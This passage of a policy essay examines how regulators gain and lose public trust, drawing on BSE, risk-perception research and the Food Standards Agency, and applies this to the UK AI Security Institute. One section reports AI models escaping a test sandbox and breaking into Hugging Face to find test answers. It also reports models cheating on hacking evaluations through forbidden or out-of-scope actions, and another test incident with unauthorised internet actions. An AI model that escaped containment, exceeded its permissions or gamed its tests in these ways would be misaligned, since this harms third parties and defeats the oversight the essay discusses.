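Better institutions could not have prevented all the deaths, because infected cattle had been entering the food supply for several years before pathologists recognised BSE in 1986. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 that about 446,000 infected cattle had entered the human food supply before the 1989 offal ban, and about 283,000 more between the ban and the end of 1995. Most of these animals were at an early stage of infection and probably carried little risk, and the ban kept much of the most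 dangerous tissue out of human food. Even so, the figures suggest that the exposures that mattered most came early.

This means the delays of 1987 to 1989 did more harm than the better-known failures of the 1990s. The government could have taken sick cattle out of food in February 1988 instead of August. In June 1988, two doctors called in the *British Medical Journal* for cattle brains to be kept out of food. A ban that summer would have come some sixteen months earlier than the actual one, while the number of infected animals going to slaughter was rising. Nobody can say how many of the 178 deaths this would have prevented, because nobody knows when each victim was infected. Proper enforcement after 1989 would also have helped, though Southwood thought one might never be certain whether lax enforcement had caused even one death.

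The effect on trust is easier to imagine. In 1989 a minister could have said that scientists thought a risk to people unlikely but could be wrong, and that if they were, people had already been exposed and it would take ten years or more to find out. The minister could have added that the government was removing the most suspect organs for this reason, and that slaughterhouses had to treat the rule as a matter of life and death. All of this was known or could have been worked out at the time. It is close to what the inquiry later recommended, which the Health Foundation's summary describes as reasonable precautions even where a risk to humans seems unlikely, together with openness about the risk.

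Such a statement would have reduced beef sales in 1989 and put farmers out of business, and if the scientists' best guess had been right, they would have suffered for nothing. It was reasonable for ministers to fear this. An unlikely event can happen even when the people who called it unlikely reasoned well, and people would soon stop listening to a government that issued a grave warning about every remote possibility. But ministers had options besides alarm and reassurance. They could have kept saying "unlikely" for as long as they believed it, provided they also said what would change their minds.

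Southwood's panel had asked for doctors to watch for changes in the pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), and in 1990 the government set up the Edinburgh unit to do so. Its staff spent nearly six years looking for evidence that official statements were wrong. They found it within a year of the first death from variant CJD, and the inquiry concluded that they had identified the probable link to BSE as early as was reasonably possible. The unit's work depended on trust in its ability to count and describe cases, not in a minister's judgement. But in their public statements, ministers took little account of the search they were funding or of the fact that it had not had time to produce a result.

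Other governments knew about Britain's experience and still repeated it. In the late 1990s, German ministers assured the public that the country's own cattle were free of BSE, although Germany was testing few animals. In November 2000, a month after the Phillips report, wider testing found the first case in a cow born in Germany. By mid-January, the ministers for health and agriculture had resigned.

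## How the public comes to trust or distrust a regulator

When Stephen Dorrell linked BSE to human deaths in March 1996, years of official reassurance lost credibility within days. The American psychologist Paul Slovic had already tried to explain such collapses in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), where he argued that trust usually grows slowly and that a single mistake can destroy it at once. He called this the asymmetry principle. If it holds without exception, years of sound testing would earn AISI little trust, and one serious error would destroy nearly all the trust it had. Later experiments support a weaker version, in which the damage depends on what people already thought and on the kind of mistake.

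### The asymmetry principle

In April 1992, Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 college students a list of 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant. Some reflected well on the managers, such as good record-keeping, and others reflected badly. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust, and by how much, if it were the only news they had heard (Slovic 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, the published record of the data).

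The original paper reported only how many students chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, describe a reanalysis that used every answer. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average item of bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average item of good news raised it by 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect.

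Among the individual items, falsified records and drunken employees damaged trust the most. News that a local board had the authority to close the plant raised it the most. A year without problems raised it much less, as did news that the plant followed regulations. This is awkward for AISI, which has no authority to close anything and whose best possible result is an uneventful year.

Slovic thought bad news affects trust more than good news partly because it is more definite. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day, but nobody can say how many good events a day of safe operation contains. People also tend to find bad news more believable, and those who already distrust an institution interpret later events in light of that distrust.

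His students were predicting how they would feel about an imaginary plant, which is weak evidence of how people react to real events. Eiser and White point out that if one mistake always destroyed trust, there would have been none left long ago. Eiser and two colleagues had just surveyed people in Britain about nuclear power when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so they questioned the same people again. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's attitudes before the accident still strongly predicted their attitudes after it.

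### What people already think

Slovic tested his principle on an industry that many people disliked. His students may have given more weight to bad news because it was bad (negativity bias) or because it agreed with what they already believed (confirmatory bias). The two explanations predict different results for an industry that people like better.

White and Eiser wrote six good and six bad news items and told participants that the events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which they viewed less negatively. For nuclear power, bad news again had the larger effect. For pharmaceuticals, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. White found a similar pattern with food additives. Bad news about colourings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked them, and good news about vitamins tended to have more effect than bad news.

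Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, tested whether bad news affects trust more than good news does. They studied 396 people in Britain, where opinion leaned against genetically modified (GM) food. Overall, bad news did have more effect, as Slovic would have expected. But people with clear views for or against GM food mostly interpreted events to suit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good.

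The result for undecided people is the most relevant to AISI. Someone who has never heard of the institute cannot have a settled opinion of it, though she may have one about AI or the government. If she first hears of AISI because of a mistake, Slovic's principle probably applies almost as originally stated. People who already thought well of AISI would be more likely to treat the same mistake as an exception. An institute therefore has reason to become known before anything goes wrong, but the same bias can protect institutions that do not deserve it. For example, investors who took Moody's ratings for granted in 2006 had a strong incentive to explain away an early warning.

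### Policies, events and false alarms

Slovic's list mixed single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, with standing policies, such as the careful selection and training of staff. When White and Eiser separated the two, good policies raised trust by 3.64 points and good events by 2.50, while bad policies lowered it by 4.35 and bad events by 5.10. They then ran a small study of 36 people with items written for the purpose, on a scale from −3 to +3. Good policies raised trust by 1.69, about twice as much as good events (0.83) and about as much as bad policies lowered it. Bad events still lowered trust much more than good events raised it.

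Eiser and White conclude that an organisation seeking trust should tell people about rules that constrain its behaviour rather than about individual successes. The British survey on GM food gives some support to this, because the four measures that Poortinga and Pidgeon identified as particularly important for maintaining trust in regulation are all standing arrangements: labelling GM products, consulting the public, making companies liable for damage, and having a test that could detect GM produce. On this evidence, AISI would probably gain more trust by publishing a rule on when it will tell the public that a developer has left a weakness unfixed than by announcing that it had found more weaknesses in a chatbot.

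White and Eiser also studied what happens when officials have to decide whether something is dangerous. The officials can spot a real danger, correctly conclude that there is none, miss a real danger, or raise a false alarm. Sixty-four people read about each of these outcomes at a nuclear plant, in one version where the managers were open about it and in another where they were not.

On average, plant managers who judged a danger correctly did not earn significantly more trust than those who judged it wrongly, because false alarms raised trust. Managers who shut the plant and warned local residents, only to find that a warning system was faulty, gained slightly more trust than managers who had openly dealt with a real danger. Managers who missed a real danger lost trust, and those who hid the miss lost the most. In a related study, a doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe lowered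 people's trust in doctors generally as well as in that doctor.

These results suggest that an institute can raise a false alarm without losing much trust, which British ministers in 1989 plainly doubted. But the participants read about only one false alarm each time, and Eiser and White acknowledge that they had not tested the effect of several in a row. The false alarm also did the imaginary residents very little harm. A mistaken warning about an AI model could delay a product that people wanted and cost its developer a great deal of money, and AISI needs developers' goodwill to get access to their models. The finding about doctors suggests that AISI could also lose trust if a danger were missed by its American counterpart or by a private evaluator that most people cannot tell apart from AISI.

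### Shared values and past performance

These experiments treat trust as a single quantity. The psychologists Timothy Earle, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher divide it in two in their trust, confidence and cooperation model, which they developed in the early 2000s and which opens their edited book *Trust in Risk Management* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2007). EFSA's *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (2021) summarises the model. Trust, defined more narrowly than usual, comes from judging that an institution's intentions and values resemble one's own. Confidence comes from experience or evidence of past performance, which leads people to expect similar performance in future. Either can make people willing to cooperate, for example by following advice or accepting a technology.

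In the model, trust also affects confidence, because people's view of an institution's values influences how they interpret its record. For example, AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5, which OpenAI then fixed. Someone who thinks AISI exists to protect the public will take this as evidence that it does its job. Someone who thinks it exists to help the AI industry could take it as evidence that AISI helps companies get their products to market. More test results would not settle the disagreement, because they disagree about whom the institute works for.

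By 1996 MAFF had lost public trust in both its performance and its values, because it had been wrong about human health and appeared to care more about farmers than about consumers. A successor could quickly address doubts about its values by declaring that it served consumers and organising itself accordingly, but it needed time to build a record of performance. A new body without a scandal behind it can also start with its values, showing them in its first year through what it decides to test and whom it consults, while confidence in its performance takes longer.

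In *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* (2008), two of the model's developers argued that the link between trust and perceived risk depends on how morally important people think an issue is and how much they feel they know about it. The part about knowledge rested partly on an influential study that Siegrist and George Cvetkovich had published in 2000. They asked 90 students about 25 risks and found that students who had confidence in the authorities saw less risk, but only for hazards they felt ignorant about. This seems intuitive, since people who cannot judge a danger themselves have to rely on other people's judgment.

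That result did not hold up in a much larger test. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 risks, having registered their main analysis in advance. People with more confidence in the authorities saw less risk, but the link was modest (a standardised effect of −0.16). It was slightly stronger when people felt they knew more, the opposite of the original result. In analyses the researchers had not fully specified beforehand, the link was also stronger when people felt they had too little personal control over a risk. If that finding is replicated, it suggests that people turn to authorities less because they lack information than because they cannot protect themselves. An institute could then not expect trust to matter less as people learned more about AI.

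The replication did not test the model's distinction between values and performance, which remains useful. Participants also rated their confidence in the authorities responsible for different areas on a seven-point scale. Those responsible for firefighting averaged 5.28 and those responsible for social media 2.77, with only lobbying and climate change scoring lower. Artificial intelligence was not on the list, and the participants were mostly young, many of them students in Germany and the Netherlands. Still, a new body that oversees a digital technology may well start with less public confidence than one that oversees surgery or railways.

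### Cause or consequence

All this research assumes that trust in a regulator matters because it changes what people do or accept. Poortinga and Pidgeon questioned that assumption in a second paper, *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005). They compared two accounts of why people who trust regulators also tend to accept GM food. In the first, people decide whether they trust the regulator, use this to judge the risks and benefits, and then accept or reject the food. In the second, they start with a general feeling about GM food, and what they say about its regulators largely expresses that feeling. They analysed three sets of British survey data and concluded that the second account fitted the data better.

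Surveys struggle to show whether trust produces acceptance or acceptance produces trust, because both accounts predict that the two go together. When people are questioned only once, statistical models of either account may fit their answers about equally well. A third factor, such as a person's general attitude to government or new technology, could also produce both. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a review by one of the researchers most associated with the importance of trust, acknowledges that most studies in the field are surveys that provide limited information about causes, and calls for more experiments.

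Surveying people at two different times helps a little to separate cause from effect. Pauer and colleagues cite a study that measured trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident and found that it predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. Those responses cannot have caused the earlier trust. But being comfortable with nuclear power for a long time might have led people both to trust its managers before the accident and to stay calmer after it. Experiments are also hard to interpret, because almost any information that makes a regulator look better also makes the technology look safer.

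The answer affects how an institute should interpret its own ratings. If trust mostly follows from people's feelings about AI, AISI's standing will rise and fall with the industry's reputation, and a bad poll will be little evidence about the quality of its tests. Ministers who hope a respected institute will make people more willing to use AI would also be disappointed. The truth is probably somewhere between the two accounts. General feelings about nuclear power can hardly explain why Slovic's students responded so strongly to a board that could close the plant, since they learned nothing new about nuclear power itself.

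### Trust in food after BSE

Britain after BSE is the best-documented case of a country regaining trust in the oversight of a risk, and trust recovered faster than the asymmetry principle predicts. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, used the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, to track British confidence in the organisations that develop and control biotechnology. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, a period in which the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. By 2002 it had risen to 50%, even though the agriculture ministry admitted in 2000 that British farmers had unknowingly planted thousands of acres with unapproved GM seed.

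The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened between the second and third surveys, but it could hardly have caused the whole recovery in confidence, because James and Marks found that confidence in industry and universities recovered too. Press coverage of GM crops had peaked in 1999 and then became less hostile. James and Marks suspect that people's existing attitudes and general knowledge of science also softened the effect of bad news. Each of the three surveys sampled different people, so James and Marks could not tell who had changed their minds or why.

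More recent figures for the Food Standards Agency itself come from *Food and You 2*, a survey it has run since 2020. *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, which the polling company Ipsos wrote for the agency, reports that 78% of respondents in late 2022 trusted it to make sure that food "is safe and what it says it is". This fell to 69% by mid-2023, recovered somewhat in the next wave, and returned to 69% before the 2024 general election. A separate and more frequent tracker, which covers only people who know something about the agency, moved between 55% and 63% in 2023 and 2024.

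The drop in 2023 was the first since the survey began, and it does not appear to reflect the public's judgment of the agency's work. Confidence in the food supply chain fell from 76% to 68% at the same time, and trust in government was also falling amid heavy coverage of misconduct by people in power. Pettifer (2026) concluded in *Our Chief Executive's speech to the International Heads of Food Agencies Forum* that the FSA only partly controls its own reputation. Trust fell further among younger people, people short of food and people with food allergies or intolerances, some of whom depend most on official advice.

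Almost everyone who stopped saying they trusted the FSA said instead that they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and active distrust stayed low. A single trust score would not have shown this. Ipsos distinguishes low trust from distrust because people who are merely unsure go on eating much as before, whereas people who suspect a regulator of deceiving them are more likely to change what they do. The British public showed this kind of distrust in March 1996, when they stopped buying beef.

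Confidence in food itself has hardly suffered. In the latest figures Pettifer gave, in April 2026, 89% of consumers were confident that the food they bought was safe. That is the result a food regulator most wants, but several things other than the regulator's work could have produced it.

*Recuperating from BSE* argues that supermarkets are one explanation for public confidence in food safety, because they were tightening their control over suppliers anyway. Four chains now control about two-thirds of the British grocery market, and a shopper who trusts one of them does not need an opinion about anyone else in the supply chain. In a 2023 survey, 81% of people were confident that shops and supermarkets made sure food was safe, compared with 54% for takeaways and 39% for delivery services. The same agency oversees the safety of all of them, so its reputation cannot explain the difference.

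Memories also fade. In 2013 inspectors found horse meat in products sold as beef, and many shoppers told the consumer group Which? that they had changed their habits. Yet when the FSA asked people that year which food issues concerned them, without suggesting any, only 5% mentioned horse meat, falling to 2% and then 1% in the next two waves of the survey. Concern about BSE was far deeper, and people had died of it, but new human cases peaked around 2000 and then declined, so people had less reason to think about it each year. Trust would probably have recovered somewhat without any reform. Shoppers also have to buy food and cannot inspect abattoirs themselves, so they have little choice but to trust someone.

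The FSA may still have made a difference, and a comparison of six countries by the sociologist Unni Kjærnes and colleagues, summarised by Ipsos, suggests how. It found that trust in food depended on trust in the state, trust in the industry and people's view of the relationship between the two. Where trust in food was high, trust in the state made up for distrust of the industry. BSE had damaged trust in the state and people's view of that relationship, since MAFF seemed to be on the producers' side, and a food agency outside MAFF could plausibly repair the relationship. But nobody can observe how far the supermarkets and the passage of time would have restored trust without the agency, so the size of its contribution remains a matter of judgement.

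The European Union made a similar reform when it created the European Food Safety Authority in 2002. Twenty years later, in the 2022 Eurobarometer on food safety, about two-thirds of respondents trusted EU institutions for information on food risks, roughly the same share as trusted national authorities. Official bodies still trailed doctors, university scientists and consumer organisations, who have little to do with governing and, in most people's view, nothing to sell.

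### Who the public wants to oversee AI

*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports strong British support for independent oversight of AI, based on a nationally representative poll of 1,928 adults that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran in late 2025. In the poll, 89% said it was important that AI "is regulated independently", and only 1% said it was not important at all. Most also supported mandatory safety testing (82%) and wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful systems (89%). AISI tests by agreement with developers and cannot halt the use of any system, so most respondents want considerably stronger oversight than they have.

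The public also doubts that the government is on its side. The poll found that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Earle, Siegrist and Gutscher would call this a lack of trust rather than of confidence, because it concerns values and not competence. Kjærnes likewise found that the relationship between state and industry was very important to trust in food. AISI is part of the government and works closely with the companies, so people who know nothing else about it could distrust it for both reasons.

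None of the questions that Parker reports mentioned AISI. Someone who demands an independent regulator for AI may not know that a government institute already tests the most advanced models, or may know about AISI and consider it inadequate. These two people would need quite different things from AISI. The FSA has a large advantage here because people see its logo on hygiene ratings at restaurants and takeaways, and AISI has no equivalent. Pettifer considers this familiarity valuable because the agency does not have to introduce itself in an emergency.

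The wording of the questions also limits what can be concluded from the poll. For example, 89% of respondents wanted companies to hold AI products back until they were "proved to be safe", even if that meant delay. No evaluator can prove that a frontier model is safe, as the British government admitted when it founded AISI, so taken literally the respondents were asking for a ban. Most of them probably meant that companies should test products properly first. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and this one described the delay mildly, as something that "slows things down". Support might have been lower if the question had mentioned a delay to a useful medical tool. The word "independently" is also ambiguous, because respondents could have taken it to mean independent of the companies being tested, as AISI is, or independent of the government, which AISI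 is not.

Small changes in wording matter even when people know the organisation. In a single wave of *Food and You 2*, 69% trusted the FSA to make sure that food was safe and honestly described, while 78% trusted it to protect them from food-related risks. People can also answer a different question from the one asked. Eiser and White found that respondents rated friends and family highly as sources of information about the risks of mobile phones, while also saying that they knew more about those risks than their friends did. They had apparently reported how much they trusted their friends in general. If a poll asked whether people trusted AISI, many would likewise have to substitute their opinion of the government, technology companies or AI. A pollster could reduce the problem by first asking whether people had heard of the institute and what they thought it did, and then asking whether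 they trusted it to do a particular task, such as warning the public that a model could help someone attack a hospital's network.

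## Whether credibility can be built before a disaster

For an AI safety institute, a "first major failure" could be any of four events. A prominent AI disaster could involve a system no institute had examined. A system the institute had tested could later cause harm. The institute could look for a particular danger, fail to find it, and then see it occur. Or it could make a serious error, such as publishing a false result or losing control of a test.

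These events give the public different reasons to think less of the institute. A disaster caused by a system the institute never examined suggests that it lacks access or powers, but is weak evidence about the quality of its staff. When a tested system does harm, the developer or ministers may have gone ahead despite an accurate warning from the testers. A missed danger is evidence that the tests were inadequate, although even excellent testers miss some dangers. The institute is wholly responsible only for its own errors. Few people will sort through these possibilities in the week after a disaster, so an institute has reason to explain them earlier.

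### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed this and did not know about it for several days. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

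The breach was prominent, but whether it was a disaster is debatable. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), records damage to the company's infrastructure but no theft of customer data. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked whether it might be the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some security experts had thought necessary before governments would act. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed American nuclear regulation. By that standard, whether an accident becomes a turning point depends partly on how people respond to it.

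The breach was also partly a case of harm from a system that AISI had tested. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported AISI's results for Sol, though not for the unreleased model, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened both models' safeguards for its own test. AISI did detect the underlying tendency, finding that every model it tested sometimes cheated on hacking tests by taking actions that were out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. But AISI published this on the day OpenAI explained the breach, too late for the public to treat it as a warning. If it had published a month earlier, it could now point to a danger that it had described before the public saw it happen.

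AISI made an error of its own that month, when models it was testing took unauthorised actions on the open internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported the incident, and OpenAI described it as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

Most of the criticism after the breach fell on OpenAI and on the lack of binding rules. One security researcher asked Kahn and Forlini why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British Parliament's science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the breach. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether developers' tests were robust enough and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient, but not how well AISI had tested Sol. This spared AISI some awkward questions, but it may also mean that few people had expected AISI to prevent such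 a breach.

### The argument for starting early

The case for building credibility before a disaster has four premises. People judge a failure partly by what they already think of the organisation responsible, and a good reputation takes time to build. People are also more likely to act on a warning from an organisation they trust, and an institute already has the means to earn that trust.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, illustrates the first premise. Suppose that an institute is either sound or poor, and that a certain failure is three times as likely from a poor institute as from a sound one. The rule is easiest to apply to odds:

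odds that it is sound, after the failure = odds before × (chance of the failure if sound ÷ chance if poor)

Someone who is 80% confident that the institute is sound starts with odds of 4 to 1. The failure multiplies those odds by one third, which gives 4 to 3, or 57% confidence. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 1 to 3, or 25%.

Both people lose about the same number of percentage points, so a good reputation does not make the fall much smaller. But the first person still thinks the institute is more likely sound than not, and has some reason to listen to its explanation. With these numbers, a good reputation keeps confidence above 50% after one failure, but a second failure of the same kind would leave the two people at 31% and 10%.

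The assumption that a miss is three times as likely from a poor institute as from a sound one matters as much as the starting level of confidence. A disaster involving a system the institute never saw is about as likely whether the institute is sound or poor, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. A concealed error is much more likely from a poor institute, so it should change minds a great deal. An institute can also influence how people interpret an honest miss by explaining beforehand how often good tests miss things. If people came to see a miss as only one and a half times as likely from a poor institute, the first person's confidence would fall from 80% to 73% instead of to 57%.

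People don't actually apply Bayes' rule. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people with clear views about GM food interpreted events to fit those views, a tendency that would protect a well-regarded institute even more than Bayes' rule implies. Experiments on public agencies give the premise only qualified support. *Managing bureaucratic reputation in the face of crises* (2022), which gave American adults invented scenarios, found that an agency's earlier reputation was important to how people judged it in a crisis, but not in the way communication theories predict. In a study of 273 Dutch participants, Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) found that organisations that broke the news of a crisis themselves kept more trust if they had a good reputation beforehand.

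A real mistake by the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, gives a better idea of how much damage to expect. Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra knew that the AFM was about to announce an error in its supervision in June 2016. For *Breaking bad news without breaking trust* (2018), they surveyed 819 people five days before the announcement and 564 of them again two days after it. Among those who read a critical news article as part of the study, ratings of the AFM's competence fell by about half a point on a five-point scale. Ratings fell by 0.22 among those given no article, many of whom had already seen the news. The articles did not significantly lower ratings of the AFM's honesty or concern for citizens.

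The participants belonged to the AFM's own consumer panel, and about half invested in the stock market, so they knew the regulator better than most Dutch people did. Their reaction to a familiar regulator fits the argument for early standing, but the study had no unfamiliar regulator for comparison.

The second premise, that standing takes time to build, is true only if good work is hard to recognise. In the Bayesian example, raising people's confidence that an institute is sound from 50% to 80% takes evidence that is four times as likely from a sound institute as from a poor one. If each year of visible work is one and a half times as likely from a sound institute, this takes between three and four years. If each year's evidence is only 1.1 times as likely, because the public sees only that nothing went wrong, it takes almost fifteen. British confidence in the organisations that oversee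 biotechnology rose by 16 points in three years, so quick gains are possible, but many of those organisations were already well known.

The third premise matters most to the public, because a warning protects nobody if people ignore it. According to Kahn and Forlini, officials and others had often dismissed predictions of an incident like the Hugging Face breach as hypothetical or alarmist. Peter Wallich, a former AISI employee, told them that people had frequently dismissed the idea of AI systems acting against their users' wishes as science fiction. Some of the loudest warnings had come from AI companies, and critics suspected them of advertising their products' power. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable rules. A public institute has no product to advertise, but it does have an interest in protecting its budget.

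As for the means, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) notes that the British regulators of medicines, food and nuclear power all include public trust or confidence among their stated aims. AISI can also point to results. Narayan said in March, in a parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers then dealt with before release. But AISI has no equivalent of the local board's authority to shut the plant, which impressed Slovic's students most. The fourth premise is therefore only partly true, and an institute can't make up for that missing authority by communicating better.

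### Whether reform needs a disaster

A serious objection from political science is that governments rarely create strong regulators until something terrible has happened. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) write that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change what governments pay attention to. He calls an event a potential "focusing event" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of worse, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. If reform depends on focusing events, AISI cannot expect much reform before a disaster, however good its work.

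American drug law is a standard example. In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the weak Food and Drugs Act of 1906. To show why it was needed, the FDA exhibited products that were legal under the old law, in a display that a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". According to *Part II* of the agency's official history, it included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that had slowly killed people who drank it. The bill still spent five years in Congress. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, without testing the solvent, a close relative of antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and in June 1938 President Roosevelt signed a law that required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

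The deaths clearly mattered, but the campaign for the law had begun before them. The legal scholar David Cavers wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some new law, and that its supporters fought mainly to preserve its essential provisions. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) reports that by 1937 most of the arguments were over but Congress had stalled. *Drugs that will take little lives*, by the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes an official report that presented the deaths as an avoidable tragedy that called for a change in the law. Legislators then used that report to redraft the bill.

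The disaster therefore made the law more urgent and probably much stronger. But Congress already had a bill to strengthen, and officials who had spent years documenting gaps in the old law could explain why the deaths had happened. Without that preparation, Congress might have banned only one solvent.

Disasters are also an unreliable way to get good policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that many fail to produce reform, and that the opportunity lasts only while the public and the media are paying attention. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the next year, but American school shootings often change little despite enormous attention. DeLeo and colleagues add that many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes, so a new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything.

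Governments can even learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the United States did so after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The emergency response had gone reasonably well, yet Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief, into the new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism took priority. Birkland concludes that the new emphasis left the country less able to deal with natural disasters, as became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, though he also traces part of FEMA's decline to decisions made before the attacks.

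After the Hugging Face breach, the quickest to respond were those who already knew what they wanted. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Perrigo reports that many AI companies signed an open letter the next day urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download, and that dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced an alliance to build such models for cyber-defence three days later. On 30 July the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the president for an investigation with independent auditors. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) made a similar appeal to Congress the following day. An institute that the public already trusted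 could have used those ten days to explain what had happened and which proposals would have prevented it, instead of spending most of them introducing itself.

American policy had started to change before the breach. Kahn and Forlini date the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, alarming national security officials and financial regulators. In early June the president signed an order that invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out a licensing scheme, so it fell far short of what Congress did in 1938. Still, officials were responding to evidence of what a model could do rather than to deaths, and AISI's job is to produce that kind of evidence.

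### High expectations and false reassurance

A good reputation could also make a failure worse, because people feel let down by those they relied on. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) found that in the American car industry, makers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty for product recalls. Drivers who had paid extra for reliability presumably felt cheated when they did not get it.

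People seem especially sensitive to harm from something that is supposed to protect them. Koehler and Gershoff's *Safety First?* used five studies to examine people's tendency to choose safety products that are less protective overall to avoid a very small chance that the product itself will hurt them. This tendency was weaker when the product failed to act than when it actively did harm. If the same is true of institutions, the public would forgive AISI more readily for missing a dangerous model than for causing damage during its own tests.

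The evidence on public bodies is more encouraging than the evidence on cars. In two experiments with 304 and 582 participants, *Reputation Shocks and Recovery in Public-Serving Organizations* found that people who cared about an organisation's mission reacted more strongly to both good and bad news about it. WU Vienna's *Public-serving organizations hit by crises* summarises related research in which such supporters took a scandal harder but appeared more forgiving while the organisation recovered. High expectations may deepen the initial disappointment without prolonging it. An institute can also limit disappointment by not promising too much. Carmakers have a commercial reason to promise reliability, whereas the British government said from the start that AISI's tests could miss dangers.

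More troubling, the public might trust an institute that does not deserve it. In the Bayesian example, a poor institute could also start at 80%, and people would then be slower to notice how bad it is. The credit rating agencies benefited from such undeserved trust before 2008.

A sound institute can also get worse without the public noticing. Chris Canal, who runs an AI evaluation company called EquiStamp, told Axios that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before its release and now sometimes have as little as five days. A reputation earned through five-week tests would make the five-day ones more credible too. Early trust is therefore safe only if the institute keeps publishing what people need to judge whether it still deserves that trust, including how long it had with each model and what it could not check.

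The hardest problem is that nobody sees a harm that did not happen. Governments and companies spent heavily to fix the millennium bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided the danger had never been real. Narayan's answer about vulnerabilities invites the same response, because a sceptic can always say that nobody would have exploited them. AISI could reply more convincingly if it published dated forecasts, such as an estimate of when freely downloadable models will be able to complete its 32-step network attack. Outsiders could then check whether it was right without waiting for a disaster. Accurate forecasts would give people some reason to believe its next warning, though they would not show that it had prevented anything.

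### A fertility regulator without a founding disaster

Britain has created at least one respected regulator without a disaster. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born healthy in Oldham in 1978. Her doctors had succeeded, but their work raised the question of what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos in a laboratory. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry, whose members included a lawyer and a theologian as well as doctors and scientists.

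In 1984, the Warnock committee recommended that a statutory authority license fertility clinics and embryo research, and that growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days be a crime. Three members opposed any research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research. The committee published their dissents with the report, so readers could see that the 14-day limit was a compromise rather than a scientific finding.

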